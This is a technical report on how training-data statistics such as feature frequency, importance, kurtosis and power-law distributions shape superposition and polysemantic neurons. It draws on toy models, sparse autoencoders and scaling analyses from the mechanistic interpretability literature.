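# How training data statistics shape superposition and monosemanticity in learned representations

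## Features, neurons and superposition: what the terms mean and how they are measured

A neural network passes its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights between layers until the network's outputs fit the training data, but nobody chooses in advance what each neuron responds to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts, work out what the activations represent after training.

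A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single recognisable thing, like the neurons that detect curves in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. How much they share depends partly on how often each property occurs in the training data, which properties occur together, how many examples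 there are and in what order they come.

### Features and feature directions

For most purposes, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in French", but the term has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found "any function of the input" too loose because it admits mixtures like "cat plus car". They found "any property that people can understand" too strict, since a network that predicts protein folding might pick up a chemical structure before chemists do. They instead defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter generates the features, and each one is a coordinate of the input.

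Most of the theory rests on a simple additive model. Take d features with values f₁ to f_d, where zero usually means that the feature is absent, and a hidden layer of m numbers, h. Then

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional activation space. The features may be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear.

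For a trained network, this equation is called the linear representation hypothesis. The old finding that word vectors support arithmetic is evidence for it. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites evidence against it from an experiment on InceptionV1, in which scaling up one layer's activations without changing their direction could change the label from "cougar" to "fire screen". That should not happen if direction represents the concept and length represents only its intensity. The essay still concludes that networks hold a great deal of their information linearly, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

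To read feature i back out of h, the simplest method is a dot product with its own direction:

wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summing over all j other than i

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. Perpendicular directions do not interfere, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m of them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m, for any fixed tolerance on the overlap.

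### Superposition

Loosely, then, superposition means more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a stricter definition. A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other in the set, and if a single decoder (any function from h back to feature values) recovers all of them to a chosen accuracy. Without the demand for recovery, a heap of directions that nobody could read would count. They measure accuracy feature by feature:

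R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ]

Here f̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate and E is the average over the data. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the estimate is no better than always guessing the feature's mean.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Their directions are opposite, so h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Both estimates are exact unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both estimates are zero. Each feature's mean squared error is therefore p², and dividing it by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), gives R² = 1 − p/(1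 − p).

With the same weights, the score is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and 0.57 at p = 0.3. A purely linear decoder never scores above 0.5, however rare the features are. The number of features that fit into a layer therefore depends on both the data and the decoder. The data matter because interference does damage only on inputs where features collide.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. But a neuron can also respond to more than one feature when the layer has no more features than neurons, as a two-dimensional example can show.

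Let two features lie along the two neuron axes, so that neuron 1 has activation f₁ and neuron 2 has activation f₂. Both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. They become w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2, and the activations are

h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The features are still not in superposition, because w₁ · w₂ is zero and w₁ · h returns exactly f₁, with no interference. Rotating back restores the original layer. Testing for polysemanticity therefore requires measuring how neurons respond, while testing for superposition requires measuring the angles between feature directions and how well the features can be recovered.

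Features can lie off the neuron axes even when a network has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. An activation function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and encourages features to align with them. (Word embeddings have no such function, so their individual coordinates mean little.) *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists several reasons why features may still not align. Training may stop at a solution that performs well without giving each feature its own neuron. Two strongly correlated features may share one neuron because they rarely occur separately in the data. Mixing features may also be useful for the task itself. For example, a small ReLU network can multiply x by y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y, so its neurons respond to both inputs although there are only two inputs to represent.

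The choice of training loss can also make neurons polysemantic, as a calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Four features A, B, C and D occur equally often and never together, and each predicts a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss of language models) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse, but they gave up on this approach because of this argument and their failed experiments.

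Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

### Six statistics of the training data

Six properties of the data recur in the theories and experiments.

| Statistic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability (p) | Share of inputs on which a feature is active | Few positions in an image contain a dog's head |
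| Importance | Weight that the training loss puts on reconstructing a feature | Floppy ears matter a great deal to a classifier that must tell dog breeds apart |
| Correlation | Tendency of features to be active on the same inputs | "December" and "Christmas" turn up in the same passages |
| Kurtosis | Fourth moment relative to squared variance | High for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large |
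| Number of distinct examples | How many different inputs training uses, however often it repeats them | A thousand images shown a hundred times each, or a hundred thousand shown once |
| Order of presentation | Which examples come early, late or side by side | Easy images before hard ones |

Importance depends on the task as much as on the data. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, it is a number that multiplies each feature's squared error. In a real network, it is how much a feature improves the predictions, which nobody sets by hand. The number of examples and their order describe the sample and the training schedule, so they can change while the underlying distribution stays fixed.

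The kurtosis of a feature with mean zero is E[f⁴] / E[f²]², which equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then +1 or −1 with equal chance, both E[f⁴] and E[f²] equal p, so its kurtosis is 1/p. A feature active on one input in a hundred therefore has a kurtosis of 100. A feature that is always active but occasionally very large also has high kurtosis. This difference between rarity and kurtosis matters in the toy model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), where features can share dimensions only when their kurtosis exceeds 3.

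### How a sparse autoencoder works

An experimenter can inspect W in a toy model, but nobody knows the features or their directions in a trained language model. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns from the activations of the first. Bricken and colleagues used one version of this method.

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h at one layer. They recorded 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.
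2. Encode. Multiply h by a matrix U and add a bias b, which gives one number for each latent, as the units of the autoencoder's dictionary are called. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Their dictionaries ran from 512 latents to 131,072, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.
3. Apply a ReLU. Negative numbers become zero, and the result z = ReLU(Uh + b) says which latents are active and how strongly.
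4. Decode. Compute ĥ = Dz + c, where c is another bias. Each column of D is a direction in the original activation space, and the hope is that it matches a feature direction wᵢ.
5. Adjust U, D, b and c to lower the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

The sparsity penalty is essential because a vector of 512 numbers can be written as a sum of 4,096 directions in infinitely many ways. The method assumes that the network uses the sum with few active terms. If the network's real features are not sparse, this assumption is false, but the autoencoder still returns a dictionary.

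The penalty also falls when latents become weaker, even if the same ones fire, so training pushes their strengths below the right values. Later designs change how latents are selected. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest values on each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Latents can also stop firing altogether, and Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% go dead in very wide dictionaries without countermeasures.

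The term "encoder" means different things in the additive model and in a sparse autoencoder. In the additive model, the encoder W packs features into h, and the decoder reads them out. A sparse autoencoder's encoder reads features out of h, so it is a decoder in the additive model's terms.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a sparse autoencoder. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in h that ĥ reproduces, and it equals 1 for a perfect copy. More active latents make a better copy, so an explained variance means little without its L0.

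Neither number measures whether the latents are the network's features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, using dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. Two designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary (a cosine above 0.8). Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has recovered the true features, although the gap may be narrower in a language model, because the features in this test were severely crowded. Explained variance also gives more weight to high-variance directions, whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a standard autoencoder that used 593 latents for a group around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first word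 fragment of a text barely changed the model's output.

### Feature capacity

When W is known, R² is the most direct measure of whether a feature can be recovered from h. Computing it in a trained network requires labels for the feature and a decoder, usually a linear probe, which is a linear function fitted to predict the label from h. A low probe score does not prove that a feature is missing. In the example with two features in one dimension, no linear probe exceeds an R² of 0.5, while the ReLU decoder comes close to 1.

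Feature capacity measures geometry alone. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. One can read it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 when wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction and falls as others overlap it, and a feature with no direction at all gets 0 by convention. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Two opposite directions on a line have capacity ½ each, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have ⅔, and the five directions of a regular pentagon have ⅖. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality.

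The capacity formula contains no data, which is its main weakness for studying the effects of data. The opposite pair has capacity ½ at every p, although recovery with the ReLU decoder drops from 0.99 at p = 0.01 to 0.33 at p = 0.4. The formula also squares the overlaps, which discards their sign, so helpful and harmful overlaps count the same. Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can help reconstruction.

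Capacity also doesn't measure how polysemantic neurons are. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) adds up capacities in small networks trained on a logic task and takes a higher total as a sign of less polysemanticity. That inference doesn't hold in general, because both features in the rotated pair have capacity 1 even though both neurons are polysemantic. The paper also checks whether the neurons' weight vectors become more orthogonal, but rotation preserves orthogonality too.

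### Scores from a neuron's top examples

For image networks, and for neurons whose features nobody has listed, researchers mostly start from the inputs that activate a neuron most. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses these inputs to compute two scores, clarity and polysemanticity. The method collects a neuron's top examples (30 in its ImageNet experiments), crops each to the relevant part, and feeds the crops to a separate large model such as CLIP, which maps images with similar content to similar vectors. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. To compute polysemanticity, the method clusters the examples into two groups and sums the vectors in each group. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sums, so it is near 0 if both groups show the same kind of thing and rises as they become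 less similar.

A fixed number of examples suits some neurons better than others, since a specialised neuron may have few good ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore averages similarity over pairs from a large set of images, weighting each pair by how strongly its two images activate the neuron. Both approaches depend on the outside model's measure of similarity. A neuron that detects one visual pattern shared by cats and cars could score as polysemantic because CLIP represents cats and cars as dissimilar.

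Top examples leave out most of what a neuron does. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to occupy different activation ranges of the same neuron, so the highest range may show only one of them. A common test of written neuron explanations has a related flaw. It asks people what share of the top examples fits the explanation, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that all other inputs have no effect on the result. A neuron that responds only to dogs would pass with the label "animal", because every top example shows an animal. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead uses the correlation between explanation and activation across all inputs.

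The theme a neuron appears to represent can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia text, they concerned historical events or began with a date, and in text from books they suggested a third theme. Each theme looked convincing by itself. Shi and colleagues add that, in the same study, random directions yielded coherent-looking top examples about as often as real neurons did, which is a reason not to rely on top examples alone.

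### When a shared word looks like superposition

Words with more than one meaning also complicate measurement in language models. If a neuron fires for "bank" in a sentence about lenders and in another about a river, a standard score counts two unrelated concepts in one neuron. This is then attributed to superposition, although the neuron may just detect the word "bank".

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured this confound using 407 English nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. They built pairs of sentences that shared both the word and the sense, only the word, only the sense (through a synonym), or neither, and compared neuron activations at the target word. In all nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when the sentences shared only the word than when they shared only the sense. In the largest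 model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs sharing only the word and 0.076 for pairs sharing only the sense. Among the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form. That percentage applies only to ambiguous words, so it does not mean that 57% of all measured polysemanticity is spurious.

Sparse autoencoders do not remove the effect. Depending on model and layer, 18 to 36% of the latents active on these words responded about equally to both senses, and quadrupling the size of a GPT-2 dictionary hardly changed the share. Some of these latents may have little to do with word forms, though. The latent that Ait Hou and Hwa highlight responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, but it also fires on 47.5% of all inputs. A latent that fires this often would pass their test for almost any word without encoding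 any of them, so the result does not establish their conclusion that it encodes lexical form.

As one would expect, the effect is strongest in early layers, before the network has resolved which sense the word has in context. The excess overlap from a shared word, as a share of the range between the most and least similar pairs, falls from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last. A correction that discounts known word detectors reclassifies 6.5% of GPT-2's flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the fifty strongest detectors per word. The correction also needs text labelled with the sense of each word, so it can't be used on most corpora.

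Ait Hou and Hwa do not deny that real superposition exists, and a detector for the word "bank" is a good feature. But a researcher who scores two models, each on text from its own training corpus, could find a difference caused by the number of ambiguous words in each text rather than by shared dimensions. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a latent's top examples share a word form and, if they do, testing the latent on both senses of the word.

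## How often a feature occurs: frequency, importance and the switch to shared dimensions

Two features can share one dimension with little increase in loss if they are rarely active on the same input. But training does not always find this low-loss arrangement, and a layer with too few dimensions can also leave a feature out altogether. Leaving a feature out raises the loss more if the feature occurs often or the loss function gives it more weight. Elhage and colleagues built a small model in which they could set both frequency and weight and inspect the result, and most later theory starts from that model.

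### The ReLU toy model

The model squeezes d feature values into m numbers and then tries to restore them. Its input f is artificial. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The model computes

h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W appears twice (the weights are "tied"), so the model reads feature i along the same direction wᵢ in which it stored it. The bias b holds one number per feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

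L = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

If a feature has no direction, a positive bias outputs the feature's mean, which is the best constant guess. If a feature has a direction, a slightly negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. This also shrinks the signal, so trained models compensate with slightly longer directions.

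Without the ReLU, the model gains nothing from storing more than m features. Elhage and colleagues adapt an older result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

Storing another feature lowers the first sum, but overlap between directions raises the second. In a linear model, the added interference always cancels the gain, so the best solution keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, no matter how rarely features occur.

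The ReLU removes some of the interference between features. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The output for another feature j is then ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ), which is zero whenever the overlap plus the bias is negative. Two features with opposite directions therefore don't interfere unless both are active. As p approaches zero, nearly every input that contains any feature contains only one, so such pairs rarely interfere.

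### From dedicated dimensions to pairs and polygons

In their simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained the model, with two hidden dimensions, on five features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the two most important features got perpendicular directions and the other three got none. At p = 0.2, the four most important features formed two pairs of opposite directions, and the fifth still had none. At p = 0.1, the directions of all five features formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is positive and the model needs a negative bias to suppress it.

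Importance determines which features share dimensions first. In a model with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, the less important features started sharing first. The most important ones shared only when all features were very rare. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

To isolate the effect of frequency, Elhage and colleagues used 30 dimensions to hold 400 features with equal importance and equal p. As p fell, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and then near ½ over a wide range of p, rather than falling smoothly, because pairs of opposite directions work so well. The capacities of individual features (the fraction of a dimension each has to itself) clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a shape.

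| Capacity | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron: four features in three dimensions |
| 2/3 | Triangle: three features in two dimensions |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair: two features in one dimension |
| 2/5 | Pentagon: five features in two dimensions |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted): eight features in three dimensions |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. A layer consists of many such small groups of features in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a separate pair. Features interfere only with others in their group, which limits how many can interfere at once.

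Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly a quirk of their model, calling some of the structure "too elegant to be true". In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since proved that when the capacities of the features add up to the full number of dimensions, the features must fall into perpendicular subspaces and spread evenly within each one. All the shapes in the table fit that description. The theorem does not predict which shape appears at which p, and it applies only if training uses up the available capacity.

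Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, as they report in comments published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. The Redwood group added that the boundary between shared and unshared dimensions looks quite different with other activation functions, so the exact values of p above may not apply to other networks.

### A worked threshold

The smallest case, two features and one dimension, shows why features start to share dimensions when they become rare. The features are independent, and each is active with probability p and uniform on [0, 1] when active. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance r ≤ 1. The following comparison is this report's own calculation.

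1. Give them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and set the biases to zero. The model makes no error unless both features are active. If their values are then a and b, it outputs the difference for the larger one and zero for the smaller one, so both outputs are too low by the smaller of a and b. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p². The total cost is (1 + r)p²/6.
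2. Store only the first feature and output the mean of the second. The cost is r times the variance of the second feature, or r(p/3 − p²/4).

Sharing is cheaper when (1 + r)p²/6 < r(p/3 − p²/4), which simplifies to

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

The threshold is 0.57 for equally important features (r = 1), 0.16 for r = 0.1 and about 0.02 for r = 0.01. The switch happens because the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from collisions is proportional to p². An unimportant feature shares a dimension only when collisions are very rare, because every collision also damages the more important feature.

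The calculation compares only these two solutions, and some other choice of weights and biases could have a lower loss than both. The threshold also depends on how strong the features are when active. In the two-feature example of Shi and colleagues, where an active feature always equals 1, sharing has the lower loss below p = ½. That threshold drops to ⅓ if their alternative to sharing outputs the missing feature's mean instead of zero. This is lower than 0.57 because two equal values cancel completely, while two uniform values usually leave a difference that the model can still use.

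Elhage and colleagues mapped the same switch by training models. They varied p from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, trained ten models at each point, and recorded whether the second feature had no direction, a shared dimension or its own dimension. They found sharp borders between these outcomes and called the switch a first-order phase change, because the losses of two different solutions cross and the best weights jump from one solution to the other. Their theoretical map, like the calculation above, compares only a few hand-picked solutions. Shi and colleagues point out that the trained map is limited in a different way, because it shows the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best possible.

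### Making one feature rarer than the rest

If the two features are equally important but have different activation probabilities p₁ and p₂, the loss from sharing is p₁p₂/3 and the loss from dropping feature 2 is p₂/3 − p₂²/4. Dividing both by p₂ shows that sharing gives the lower loss when p₁ + ¾p₂ < 1. Making feature 2 rarer therefore never causes a switch from sharing to dropping it, because representing it becomes less valuable but it also collides with feature 1 less often.

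In a pentagon, a feature does get less room when it is rarer. Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features at p = 0.05 in two dimensions and varied the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it when it became more frequent and closed in when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the rare feature lost its direction.

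The difference comes from the positive overlaps. In a pentagon, a neighbour that is active by itself can produce a false reading for the rare feature. These false readings occur as often as the neighbour does, while the benefit of storing the rare feature shrinks as that feature becomes rarer. A crowded layer therefore drops rare features first. Larger models with realistic frequencies show the same pattern.

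### Confused features at high frequency

In a comment on the toy-model paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without bias terms, and found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features were important and often active, the best weights were close to w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. The model then stores only the sum of the features and outputs half of it for each. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime, because the two features can't be distinguished from the output. Elhage and colleagues had seen only correlated features merge this way.

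The losses from the worked example suggest that the regime results from leaving out the bias. For equally important features, outputting half the sum gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. McGrath's version has no bias, so it can only output zero for a dropped feature, which gives a loss of p/3. Confusing the features is then always better than dropping one, and it also beats opposite directions when p is above 0.57. With a bias, confusing and dropping are tied, and opposite directions become worse than both above the same p.

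McGrath's other observation, which matters more for larger networks, is that some combinations of frequency and importance produce two separate minima in the loss, and the better one can be much harder for training to reach. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem with the pentagon, so they trained each model several times and kept the best. The statistics of the features determine which arrangement is best, but a single training run may end in another.

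### Kurtosis as the condition for sharing

Scherlis and colleagues found a more general condition by changing the task. Their network does not restore its input. It has to compute a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has m neurons, fewer than there are features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k. The average squared error, with the best bias, is then exactly

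(k − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the second sum again runs over pairs with i ≠ j

These are the benefit and interference terms of the linear toy model, except that kurtosis now sets their relative weight and the activation probability p does not appear. High kurtosis raises the penalty for getting a feature's own contribution wrong relative to the penalty for letting directions overlap.

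The next step is to treat capacity as a budget of m dimensions and ask how to divide it among the features. Scherlis and colleagues show that if feature i has capacity Cᵢ, a little more lowers the loss at a rate of

2 [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If k is above 3, this rate falls as Cᵢ grows. The first fraction of a dimension helps more than the last, so it is better to spread capacity over many features. If k is below 3, the rate rises, so it is better to give one feature a full dimension before starting another. The m most important features then get a dimension each and the rest get nothing. If k is exactly 3, the rate is constant.

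For k above 3, the best allocation equalises the rate across all features that share dimensions. This gives two importance cut-offs. Features above λ get their own dimension, features below 2λ/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share. At k = 3 the cut-offs coincide and no features share. At k = 100 the upper cut-off is almost 50 times the lower one.

For example, a model might have six features and three neurons, with k = 18 and five of the features at importance 1. By the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, the sixth feature gets no share of any dimension if its importance is below 0.18, and a dimension of its own if its importance is above 2.1.

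How rare a feature must be to pass the threshold depends on the values it takes when active. If its nonzero values have mean zero, the feature's kurtosis is the kurtosis of those values divided by p, the probability that the feature is active. For nonzero values spread uniformly around zero, this gives 9/(5p), which is above the threshold of 3 when p is below 0.6. For values of +1 or −1 with equal probability, p has to be below ⅓. At p = ½, sharing a dimension can therefore be beneficial for the uniform features but not for the ±1 features, although both are zero equally often. It can also be beneficial for a feature with a Laplace distribution, which is never zero but has a kurtosis of 6.

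The ReLU model has no such simple formula, but comparing the two solutions suggests the same conclusion. Suppose two equally important features are always active. If their values follow an exponential distribution, storing them in opposite directions gives the same loss as dropping one. If the values are squares of exponential variables, which have a much heavier tail, opposite directions give a loss of 3 and dropping one gives a loss of 20. Sharing a dimension can therefore give a lower loss even when the features are never zero. In both models, sharing helps when the features are seldom large at the same time.

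The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic task. Shi and colleagues stress that it assumes independent, centred features and describes the optimum, which training may not find. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth variant of ReLU) activations, and all of them showed a sudden switch at low kurtosis and a region where features shared dimensions at high kurtosis.

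In the model of Elhage and colleagues, with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This never happened in the quadratic model. The quadratic model also puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group, whereas the model of Elhage and colleagues forms many small ones. A large group is harder to interpret because it forces every neuron to respond to many features, while small groups allow a choice of neurons that each respond to only a few. The same data statistics can therefore produce mildly or severely polysemantic neurons, depending on the task and the architecture.

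### Power-law frequencies and the width of the model

So far most features have been equally common, which is unrealistic for language. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the ReLU toy model to study how such frequencies affect the loss as the model gets wider. They made the i-th most common of 1,000 features active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means a steeper drop from common to rare features. On average one feature was active per input, and the width m ranged from 10 to 100.

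They also controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. Strong weight decay left only about m features with directions, which they call weak superposition. Very weak or negative decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, gave nearly all features a direction (strong superposition). This worked for every frequency distribution they tried, so weight decay can override the statistics of the data, at least in this model.

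Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the model leaves out. If it stores the m most common ones, the loss is proportional to the summed frequencies of the rest:

Σ 1/i^α over i > m, which is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α − 1)

This holds when α is above 1 and there are many more features than dimensions. The loss follows a power law in m only because the feature frequencies follow one, and its exponent depends directly on the data. The trained models that came close to this ideal had exponents close to α − 1.

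Under strong superposition, nearly every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference. If only feature j is active, the error on feature i grows with (wᵢ · wⱼ)². For two random directions in m dimensions, this squared overlap averages 1/m. Trained directions are somewhat better organised than random ones. The most common features, about m²/2 of them, had nearly equal overlaps with one another, which keeps the largest overlap as small as possible. But the typical squared overlap was still 1/m, so the loss also fell as 1/m. As long as the feature frequencies were fairly even, their exact evenness made no difference.

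The 1/m law broke down when feature frequencies fell off steeply, and the measured exponent rose above 1, close to 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues conjecture that the m²/2 most common features are so well arranged that they contribute almost nothing to the loss. The loss would then come from the remaining features, whose summed frequency is proportional to (m²)^−(α − 1), or 1/m^(2(α − 1)). This exponent reaches 1 at α = 1.5, so the statistics of the data should begin to matter again around there. They did not derive the arrangement of the directions from first principles, and they say that the true one is more complicated.

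*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) finds that without superposition a toy model learns features in sequence, so how fast its loss falls depends on how steeply the feature frequencies decline. With superposition, the loss in the middle of training fell roughly as one over the number of steps, with the same exponent for every frequency distribution in the tested range.

### Does the width law hold in language models?

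Liu and colleagues compared their prediction with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, as a feature. The final matrix of a language model has one row per token, and there are far more tokens than dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss on several text datasets with

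L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ absorbs everything that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models, which relate the loss to the number of parameters, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both figures are slightly below 1. They are evidence against weak superposition if tokens are the features, because token frequencies have α near 1 and the loss would then fall only logarithmically with m. But a language model surely represents more than tokens. If the frequencies of its real features had an α of about 1.9, weak superposition would also predict an exponent of 0.9. The overlaps between rows are more direct evidence of crowding, but even random directions would show the 1/m trend.

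Wider language models usually have more layers as well, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses from width and depth may shrink together. Shi and colleagues seem right to conclude that the fits support a connection between superposition and the scaling of language models, but that the mechanism is still unresolved.

The theory also makes two predictions that Liu and colleagues did not test. A better exponent should be impossible for ordinary language but possible in specialised domains where a few features dominate. Increasing width should stop helping once the model has as many dimensions as independent features to store, a number at least as large as the vocabulary size.

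### From partial to full representation

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to put their models into weak or strong superposition, but this does not show which one a model would reach if it were trained only to minimise its loss. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) study this question in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, using the same toy model with many more features. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at a time, and varied only the width.

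In narrow models, some features had directions of ordinary length and the others had directions of almost zero length, even though all features were statistically identical. As the width grew, more features acquired directions of ordinary length, until at a critical width all of them had one. Guo and colleagues call the two sides of this transition partial and full representation. The models always stored more than m features, so features overlapped at every width, and partial representation is not the same as weak superposition. The transition only determined whether some features were missing.

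The critical width follows from comparing what a feature costs when the model drops it and when it keeps it. Write E for the average number of active features, so that E = dp when all are equally common. Dropping a feature costs an amount proportional to E/d, whatever the width. Keeping it costs an amount proportional to

(E²/(m d)) log(d/E)

because interference grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the width. The two are comparable when m is of the order of

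E log(d/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this gives a width of about 265, up to a constant factor. The derivation approximates the interference as Gaussian noise, but the trained models followed the predicted trend as E changed. Below the critical width, the loss is roughly proportional to E and barely improves with width. Above it, the loss grows roughly with E² and falls as 1/m.

Liu and colleagues probably measured their 1/m law entirely on the full-representation side of the critical width. Their data had one active feature out of 1,000, so the formula gives a critical width of about 7 if all features are equally frequent, and their narrowest model had 10 dimensions. With less sparse data, the same models might have shown hardly any benefit from extra width.

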